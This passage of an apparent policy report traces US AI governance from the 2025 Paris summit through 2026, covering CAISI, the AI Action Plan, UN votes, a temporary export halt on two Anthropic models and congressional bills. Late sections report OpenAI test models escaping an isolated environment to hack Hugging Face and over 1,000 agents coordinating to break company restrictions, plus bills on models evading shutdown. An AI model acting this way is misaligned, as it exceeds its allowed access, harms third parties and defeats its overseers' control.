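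Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China's signature surprised some observers. The Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said that his country was willing to work with others on AI security, PYMNTS reported. China gave up nothing by taking either step, and neither is evidence of whether it would accept inspectors. Still, American officials had usually explained their reluctance by saying that China would not cooperate, and in Paris China signed the declaration while the United States did not.

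### Who was pleased and who was not

CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, urged countries not to sign the summit statement because it found the text vague and unambitious. The Trump administration also opposed the statement, but for opposite reasons. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and others had underestimated how quickly political priorities had changed. He proposed that they stop trying to rescue the summits and work on the security of the most advanced models through separate, narrower channels. He thought this would threaten Vance's programme less than broad regulation of society would, and that nothing international could succeed without American support. He suggested that the United States and China could begin with the risk of criminals and other non-state groups using AI to attack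 infrastructure, since both countries have far more to defend than such groups do. He also thought a serious AI incident might change governments' minds. His proposal fell far short of a pause, but it was a more realistic request of the administration in February 2025.

Business groups and free-market advocates were delighted with the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary regulation, and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Some people who favoured regulation were also glad to hear less about extinction. *The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, approved of the summit statement's attention to human rights and the future of work, though they too thought the summit had missed its chance.

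Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. That is true of its tone and of policy on reporting rules and international statements, but policy on a pause changed less because Biden had never proposed one either.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS noted widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would also drop "safety" from its name. On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He could reshape the institute on his own authority because Congress had not created it by law. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such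 standards would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI remained the industry's main government contact for testing, and it could still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. As before, it had no power to block a release. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not list loss of human control, which the United States had acknowledged at Bletchley as a possible source of catastrophe. CAISI could still study that risk, but it is difficult to call a danger demonstrable when it has not yet happened.

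Lutnick also gave CAISI two tasks that reflected the speech in Paris. The first was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is hard to reconcile with agreeing on a common danger threshold with them. The second was to assess rivals' AI systems, including their capabilities and whether they contained back doors. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that they performed worse than the best American models and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Knowing how far behind a rival is helps a government that wants to stay ahead, and it would also help one decide how long it could pause without losing its lead.

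## The AI Action Plan and the rejection of international control, July 2025 to August 2026

Trump's advisers delivered the action plan he had ordered in January 2025 almost exactly on time. On 23 July three of them signed "Winning the Race", the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025): Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies and does not bind companies. But it was the administration's fullest account so far of what it wanted from AI, and over the next year American officials answered international proposals in much the same terms.

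### The race and the three pillars

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio began the AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. They argued that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. They compared the contest to the space race. In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable".

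There is a reasonable argument behind this. Once a country's ministries, banks and software firms have built on one supplier's chips, cloud services and models, switching is expensive, and other firms write software for the system with the most users. On that view, a delay of a few months could permanently lose customers to competitors.

The comparison with the space race is less helpful because that race had an agreed finish, a landing on the Moon, after which both countries slowed down. The plan opens with a quotation from Trump about "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which a country would have to defend indefinitely. Biden's officials and Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued that a lead would give the United States time to be cautious. Trump's advisers did not say when, if ever, the country would be far enough ahead to use its lead that way.

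A pause would affect a race for the largest ecosystem differently from a race for the most capable model. If the United States and China both stopped training above some ceiling, American companies could go on selling chips, cloud services and existing models to the rest of the world. They would lose one selling point, the prospect of better models next year, but Chinese companies would lose it too. So if winning means having the largest ecosystem, as the advisers define it, there is a strong reason to reject a unilateral pause but a weaker one to reject a joint pause.

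The plan has three pillars. Under the first, innovation, agencies would remove regulations that hinder AI and consider steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. The advisers also wanted to encourage open-weight models, while letting developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, which matters for any later limit. The second pillar, infrastructure, had the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" and covers quicker permits for data centres, federal land to put them on, a larger electricity grid and more chip factories.

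The third pillar, international diplomacy and security, comes closest to the subject of a pause. The Commerce Department would help export American AI as a complete package of hardware, models, software and standards to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance". Trump signed an executive order on these exports in July. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the order aimed to spread American technologies, standards and governance models worldwide.

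The AI Action Plan said that too many efforts at international bodies, including the United Nations, the G7 and the G20, had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance. It still recommended continued participation, with the State and Commerce Departments using the American position in those bodies to "vigorously advocate" for rules that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

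The AI Action Plan took a much more coercive approach to export controls. It said allies should adopt American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and should not sell China what American firms could not. If allies did sell such goods, it said, Washington should consider secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The plan favored agreements among a few willing countries over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The administration was therefore already pursuing international limits on AI development, in the sense that it wanted several governments to jointly restrict China's access to computing power.

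Two of the recommendations would help a government verify a pause. One was to explore location checks built into advanced chips, to ensure that the chips were not in "countries of concern". The other was to collect more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The advisers proposed these measures only to enforce export controls and follow competitors.

### What the plan does about severe risk

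Vance had told the Paris summit in February that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the plan's introduction quotes his warning there about paralysing the technology. The plan still covers catastrophic danger more than his speech did.

One section of the AI Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier AI are poorly understood and that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Trump's advisers concluded that the military could not yet rely on such systems in high-stakes work. They recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency run a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods for keeping AI under control and resistance to attack. Scher and colleagues start from nearly the same observation but conclude that governments should stop the largest training runs.

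In another section, the advisers warned that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers. By September CAISI was describing joint security work with two companies as part of this task, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. The advisers reasoned that because American models are ahead, adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers. That is a good argument for testing and gives some support to staying ahead, since the leader sees each danger first. But early warning helps only if someone acts on it, and the advisers did not say what should happen if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release.

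That section's list of national security risks does not include loss of human control, and neither did the list Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in June.

The AI Action Plan's firmest measure on biological risk would require any institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, with enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". It would place no new duty on the developer of a model that could help design a pathogen. The measure is a sensible defence because it works whichever country's model a terrorist uses, including one that is already public.

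The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, praised these parts of the plan. It thought guarding against such weapons should be a bipartisan priority and that each proposed action on interpretability seemed useful for the security of frontier AI. None of the actions would delay a training run, so by this report's test for official answers they are substitutes for a pause.

### China's plan, three days later

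On 26 July Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by proposing a world AI cooperation organisation (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) the same day. The US and Chinese plans differ most on who should make the rules.

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
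|---|---|---|
| **Main forum** | Allies and customers of American AI | The United Nations |
| **Trade in technology** | Tighter export controls | Fewer barriers |
| **Testing** | CAISI and American developers | A common system, with countries recognising each other's assessments |
| **Data centres and power** | Build faster | Build faster |
| **Limit on training** | None | None |

The US and Chinese governments both wanted more AI, and sooner. The Chinese document called for "bold experimentation" and more computing power alongside risk assessment and emergency response. It also proposed some measures that a joint pause would need, most importantly mutual recognition of safety tests.

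The Chinese plan also served China's interests. Removing technology barriers would chiefly mean lifting the American chip controls. China has more support at the UN, where most members are developing countries that want access to AI, than it would in a group of American allies. Li risked little by offering cooperation when the United States was unlikely to accept. The offer is evidence that China was willing to discuss AI safety in public, but not that it would have stopped training any AI systems.

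### Trump's offer to verify a treaty

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the declaration unexpected. The convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created a system for checking compliance. It had avoided the subject for most of the time since.

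Trump offered to use AI to verify compliance with a biological weapons treaty. He did not propose a treaty on AI, though he added that AI "also can be dangerous". Still, the offer bears on the claim that rivals can never verify each other's compliance. A secret biological weapons programme can fit into an ordinary laboratory and look like vaccine research, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A president who believed that inspectors could police biological weapons had less reason to dismiss policing AI training as impossible. However, although a large data centre is easy to find, it is hard to tell what it is computing.

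Little came of the offer. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), by a specialist who has attended meetings on the convention for 29 years, follows it up to December. The offer took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan for it. American delegates submitted no working paper to the December negotiations in Geneva, where governments were discussing a new group on verification. Instead, the State Department held a lunchtime event on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, said AI might help fill in the reports that states exchange, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would establish that an AI verifier worked, the speakers sidestepped the question.

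### Kratsios at the Security Council

The day after Trump's speech, the Security Council held a debate on AI, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Yoshua Bengio told the members that some AI systems might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that researchers still did not know how to make them reliably follow instructions. He supported a call, made that week by more than 200 experts and former leaders, for international "red lines" on unacceptable AI risks. He said any agreement would have to be verifiable because countries might not trust each other, and that engineers were working on software and hardware for verification, as they once had for nuclear weapons.

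Speaking for the United States, Kratsios said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, and he also rejected global governance of it, according to Axios (2025). He thought a good future depended on free citizens, prudent statesmen and independent nations, and that overregulation concentrates power and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". He grouped "so-called existential risk" with social equity and climate catastrophism as ideological fixations that endanger progress.

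His objection to central control is a serious one. Whoever came to control a body that could stop any laboratory in the world from training a model could use that power against rivals or critics. Russia and China hold vetoes in the Security Council, and most members of the General Assembly have no frontier laboratories to lose. A democracy might also obey such a body more faithfully than a secretive state would.

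But the UN's two new institutions were only a panel of scientists and an annual discussion among governments. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered that the organisation was not regulating AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. An international pause would not need a world regulator either. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces for decades under bilateral treaties, with no UN body in charge. In the same speech, Kratsios praised the "cooperation of statesmen". Taken literally, that phrase allows for an agreement between the United States and China, a possibility that became relevant when the two governments turned to AI around their Beijing summit in May 2026.

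His dismissal of existential risk leaves much less room for international controls, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to accept inspectors, whoever sends them. It also departed from the Biden administration's position at Bletchley and the UN. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noticed the change in tone at the Security Council.

The Chinese delegate, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios and said that AI must remain under human control, that major countries especially should prevent an arms race, and that the UN should have the central role. He also objected to "high fences around a small yard", a phrase for American export controls. Russia's delegate warned that a race to advance AI without matching work on safety could threaten humanity's future, but argued that the Security Council was the wrong place to discuss most of it. Neither proposed a limit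 on training. Their speeches are weak evidence of what their governments would accept, but they make it harder to say that only Americans worry about the danger.

Later that autumn the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that trying to control AI through the UN or other global bodies was "counterproductive". Its delegates offered to work with other countries to encourage innovation. Axios concluded that the United States might not belong to any global agreement for dealing with AI disasters if they occurred.

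### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a second appeal much shorter than its 2023 letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him. New signatories since the 2023 letter included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

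The change in wording addressed one of the better objections from 2023, Sam Altman's point to the Senate that nobody would know what to do when a six-month pause ran out. The new statement replaced the time limit with conditions for lifting the restrictions. It also left companies free to train models that fell short of superintelligence, so it would restrict them less at first and possibly far more later.

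The signatories also did not say who would judge the scientific consensus, when a model in training would count as a step toward superintelligence, or how governments would enforce the ban abroad. Like the 2023 letter, their statement did not mention China, so an official could again read it as a request for the United States to stop alone. The more natural reading is that it called for a worldwide ban.

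The administration had in effect answered the statement a month earlier, when Kratsios called the fear behind it ideological. Consistent with that view, Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November, and none of his orders from these months restricted work toward superintelligence. The statement had more influence in Congress, where some members took up the idea of a ban.

### The vote on the scientific panel

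The General Assembly had set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. The resolution passed without a vote, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' (2025) list of that session's votes. American delegates could have forced a vote but did not, even though they cast the only vote against another text that day, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

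By February 2026 the American position had hardened. When the secretary-general nominated 40 people to the UN scientific panel on artificial intelligence, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

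The panel's members assess evidence for three years and report, and they cannot regulate anyone. An American official could reasonably doubt that experts selected by the UN will be better than CAISI's, or worry that their findings will later be used to support rules. But governments that want to agree on when AI becomes dangerous first need evidence they all accept, and most of the world had chosen this panel to supply it. The vote was more informative than the refusal in Paris a year earlier, because this time the United States objected to the institution itself rather than to a paragraph about inclusion or the environment.

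### New Delhi

Four days after the vote, India opened the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the developing world (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Kratsios led the American delegation. On 20 February he repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under bureaucracies and central control (Daily Tribune, 2026, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

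The next day the United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported endorsements from 86 countries and two international organisations. The number later rose to 89 countries and the European Union, including every member of the G7, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The endorsers therefore included Britain, which had also refused to sign in Paris.

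The New Delhi pact was easy to sign because it contained no concrete commitments and described every initiative as voluntary. The governments agreed that secure and trustworthy AI is the basis for public trust and economic benefit, and they listed aims such as wider access, skills and scientific discovery. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) described the pact as reflecting a worldwide shift toward voluntary safety measures and faster innovation, which is close to what Vance had asked for in Paris.

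The administration was willing to sign a statement on AI alongside China when the statement imposed no obligations and the forum was not the UN. This rules out the explanation that it refused to sign in Paris because it objected to signing anything China had signed.

On the day Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chain for chips and AI, LatestLY reported. Jacob Helberg, who as a member of the China commission had said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, attended as under secretary of state. Torres and Richards (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, described the summit as the first major test abroad of the Action Plan and welcomed the effort to make American technology the global standard. In this period the administration put its serious international work on AI into coalitions of suppliers and buyers, which can restrict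 China but provide no way to reach an agreement with it.

### June 2026: a voluntary review and a compulsory halt

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on government review of new AI models. Companies could choose whether to submit their models, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). A company could decline the review and still release its model on schedule, so the order does not limit releases. Biden's 2023 order had at least required developers to report large training runs and test results.

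Ten days later, late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two models of the same generation. The White House feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, Garekar reported. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

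The department used export controls, under which letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export (a "deemed export"). Fortune (2026) reported that the order therefore covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic employees who were not citizens. A company that sells access over the internet does not normally know its customers' nationality, so Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans.

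The government did not publish the order, which made its legal basis hard to assess, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed out. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The ban lasted 18 days, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), though press accounts often call it a two-week ban.

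The episode showed that the executive branch could take two of the most capable models in the world off the market in an evening, without a new law, a public hearing or a finding by CAISI. The move also somewhat reduced an American company's lead, which officials had spent three years calling too valuable to risk. Evidently they would accept a delay when they thought a particular model was dangerous enough.

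The episode is much weaker evidence about a pause in the sense used here, because the order restricted access to finished models. Anthropic could have continued training its next model, although the ban on its foreign staff using these two may have slowed some research. Other American laboratories kept training and selling models as before, and the government asked nothing of China. The United States lost 18 days of sales and use of the two models, but no comparable amount of development progress.

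Export law would also be poorly suited to halting training. The Commerce Department might forbid foreign nationals from working on a model before its release, which would hurt any laboratory that employs many of them, but American citizens who train a model in the United States for use by Americans are not exporting anything. A company that verified its customers' nationality could in principle have kept serving Americans throughout June. To stop training, a president would need either a new statute or a broader reading of existing powers, which a court might reject.

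Anthropic asked for a statute of sorts, covering release but not training. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The June order did not publicly meet any of these conditions, and only Congress could write them into law.

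## Congress, 2025 to early September 2026: bills for dominance and bills for a ban

Between January 2025 and early September 2026, members of Congress proposed testing frontier models, stopping the construction of AI data centres and finally banning superintelligence. They also held hearings and wrote resolutions about beating China. Both efforts had support from both parties, and Congress enacted none of the proposed limits during this period.

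### Winning the race

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for safeguards on advanced AI. Most of the discussion was about chips, espionage and military power.

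Two Democrats raised a danger that American leadership in AI would not remove. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was drafting an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of a superintelligent system that the whole world would then have to deal with. Neither asked for a pause, but they had brought to a committee created to counter China the objection Max Tegmark had made to the China commission's plan, that an uncontrolled AI is dangerous whoever builds it.

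Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a "moratorium" from Trump's budget bill. The provision, which the House had passed, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. It had nothing to do with pausing AI, though its name has misled people since. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, called the vote a major setback for American leadership in *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (ITIF, 2025), arguing that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder for companies to compete with China. Senators who voted to remove the moratorium were protecting their states' power to regulate AI, so the vote is not evidence of what they thought about limits on training.

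In spring 2026 Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a nonbinding Senate resolution on American dominance in AI, with one more sponsor from each party. According to WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*, the resolution would affirm that the most powerful supercomputers and next-generation models "must be built in the United States and by U.S. companies", applaud the controls that keep advanced chips from China, and describe China's attempts to catch up as a clear and imminent threat.

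The sponsors put American computing power at 43 to 120 times China's. Taken alone, those figures suggest that a short pause would not be ruinous, but a country's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how long it could pause without falling behind. If the computing power used for the largest training runs grows four or five times a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, an advantage of that size equals two to three and a half years of growth. Yet Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind. Chinese laboratories evidently make up much of the difference through means such as better algorithms or learning from American models.

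The Senate Banking Committee took up the same theme on 11 June 2026 in a hearing called "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Several Republicans argued that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, said that Congress could no longer be a bystander as the risks of AI grew nearer, but much of her concern was about chips going to China.

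The witnesses and senators also discussed three bipartisan bills that would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. One of them, the Chip Security Act, which Cotton first introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. Its sponsors wanted to stop smuggling, but inspectors could also use the technology to enforce a joint pause, as with the location checks in Trump's action plan.

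### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, introduced a milder bill on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Government testers would attack the model as skilled criminals might and look for signs of loss of control, use as a weapon or "scheming", defined as deceiving the people who design or operate a system. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

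The bill would make participation compulsory, which goes well beyond CAISI's voluntary agreements, but it sets no standard that a model would have to meet. A company could take part, hand over everything officials requested, learn that its model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, and release the model anyway. It could also start its next training run on schedule, so the bill is an alternative to a pause rather than a form of one.

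Hawley and Blumenthal's bill might lead to stricter controls, because within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would include recommendations on licensing and proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware, which American inspectors would need to enforce a limit at home and foreign inspectors would need to check on American laboratories. The department would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. In the meantime, the government would have no power to order the laboratories to stop.

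One weakness of the bill is its threshold of 10^26 operations, which could change only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving a new definition. Biden had ordered the Commerce Department in 2023 to update the same figure regularly. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, so the programme would not have covered them unless Congress had acted again.

Critics objected that the bill went too far. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called it a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become an active one, and noted that it provided no new funding. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who co-sponsored the bill, included an Energy Department testing programme in a broader draft of her own. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, predicted that under her draft American products would fall behind those of countries without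 such costs, and that start-ups would suffer most. The concern about fixed costs is fair, though a start-up that can afford 10^26 operations is hardly small.

The Senate referred the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and the committee had taken no action on it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

### The data centre moratorium

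On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed new safeguards.

The bill opens with findings that cover much of the history of the pause debate. Sanders quoted the 2023 letter at length, including its call for a government moratorium, and also quoted the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. He cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, who had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Unlike the pauses they described, the bill's moratorium would begin on the day it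 became law, whether or not anyone else paused.

It would apply to any data centre used to develop or run AI models at scale, and to other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need. Twenty megawatts can power roughly 14,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than a third of the smallest cluster that owners had to report under Biden.

Lifting the moratorium would take at least one more act of Congress. The new legislation would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. It would have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, received no subsidies, created union jobs and had the consent of the communities around them. It would also have to end the moratorium expressly. A future Congress could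 instead repeal the moratorium with a single bill, but if Congress did nothing, it would last indefinitely.

The moratorium would not stop companies from training models on chips they had already installed, and for a while they could probably train larger models by moving chips from other work. It would start to slow them once their plans depended on data centres that had not been built. Someone worried about superintelligence might therefore find it too weak, because companies could still improve their algorithms without new data centres, and too broad, because it would also block a data centre meant only to run existing models for hospitals.

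The export clause is the part of the bill most relevant to an international agreement. From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones Sanders wanted for the United States. Most countries buy their best AI chips from American designers, so the clause would give them a strong incentive to pass such laws. It would also stop American companies from avoiding the moratorium by building data centers abroad, for example in the Persian Gulf. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presented the clause as a way to stop a global race to build an AI that destroys the planet.

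But other countries would find it hard to respond to the incentive. The comparable laws would presumably have to cover jobs, wealth-sharing, electricity prices and subsidies as well as safety. Britain and Japan have no such laws, and China, which subsidises its computing industry heavily, would have to change far more of its economy than it would to ban large training runs. A clause that required only a matching limit on training would have been much more likely to get other countries to adopt one.

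The Texas Association of Business (2026) said the moratorium "hands the future to China". The association was partly right, since China makes its own AI chips and would have kept building. But it did not account for the export clause, which would have cut China off from the American chips it still buys, or for the American data centres that would have kept running. China's gain would have depended mainly on how long Congress took to agree on Sanders's conditions, which it might never have done. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which already had the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

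In April 2026 Sanders held a public panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has advised the Chinese government on AI governance, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He called for an international treaty. The panel had no official standing, and neither scholar could commit the Chinese government to anything. It was still unusual, because American politicians had spent three years saying what China would never accept, and very few had invited Chinese experts to discuss it in public. The call for a treaty also added a proposal to negotiate, which the moratorium bill lacked.

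### Bills after the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress responded with several narrower bills.

Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Possible triggers include a model hiding its capabilities or evading a shutdown order, and conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that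 took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran's proposal would give the government a clear legal basis for the kind of order that the Commerce Department improvised from export rules in June. The power would apply to a single model after something has gone wrong or seems about to, so other companies could keep training. Such a power would also make foreign governments nervous about relying on American AI. Politico noted a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

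In August, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. They were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill is more modest. According to Whitesides' press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, CAISI would track how well AI systems do AI research by themselves and could ask the companies it works with how much of their development happens without human review. Governments would need such figures to agree on when to slow down, but the two representatives proposed neither a limit nor talks with another country.

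Other members proposed weaker or less settled plans. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft for a national framework, ArcaMax reported. Obernolte said it would help the United States continue to lead the world. On 3 September, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

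### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On the same day, Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a far stronger measure. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar published a summary on 3 September and introduced the bill on 23 September.

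Sanders and Casar based their case largely on the companies' own conduct. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office said that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice. The office also listed promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models advanced faster than their safeguards. The two legislators thought none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and they proposed to make stopping mandatory.

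#### What the ban would cover

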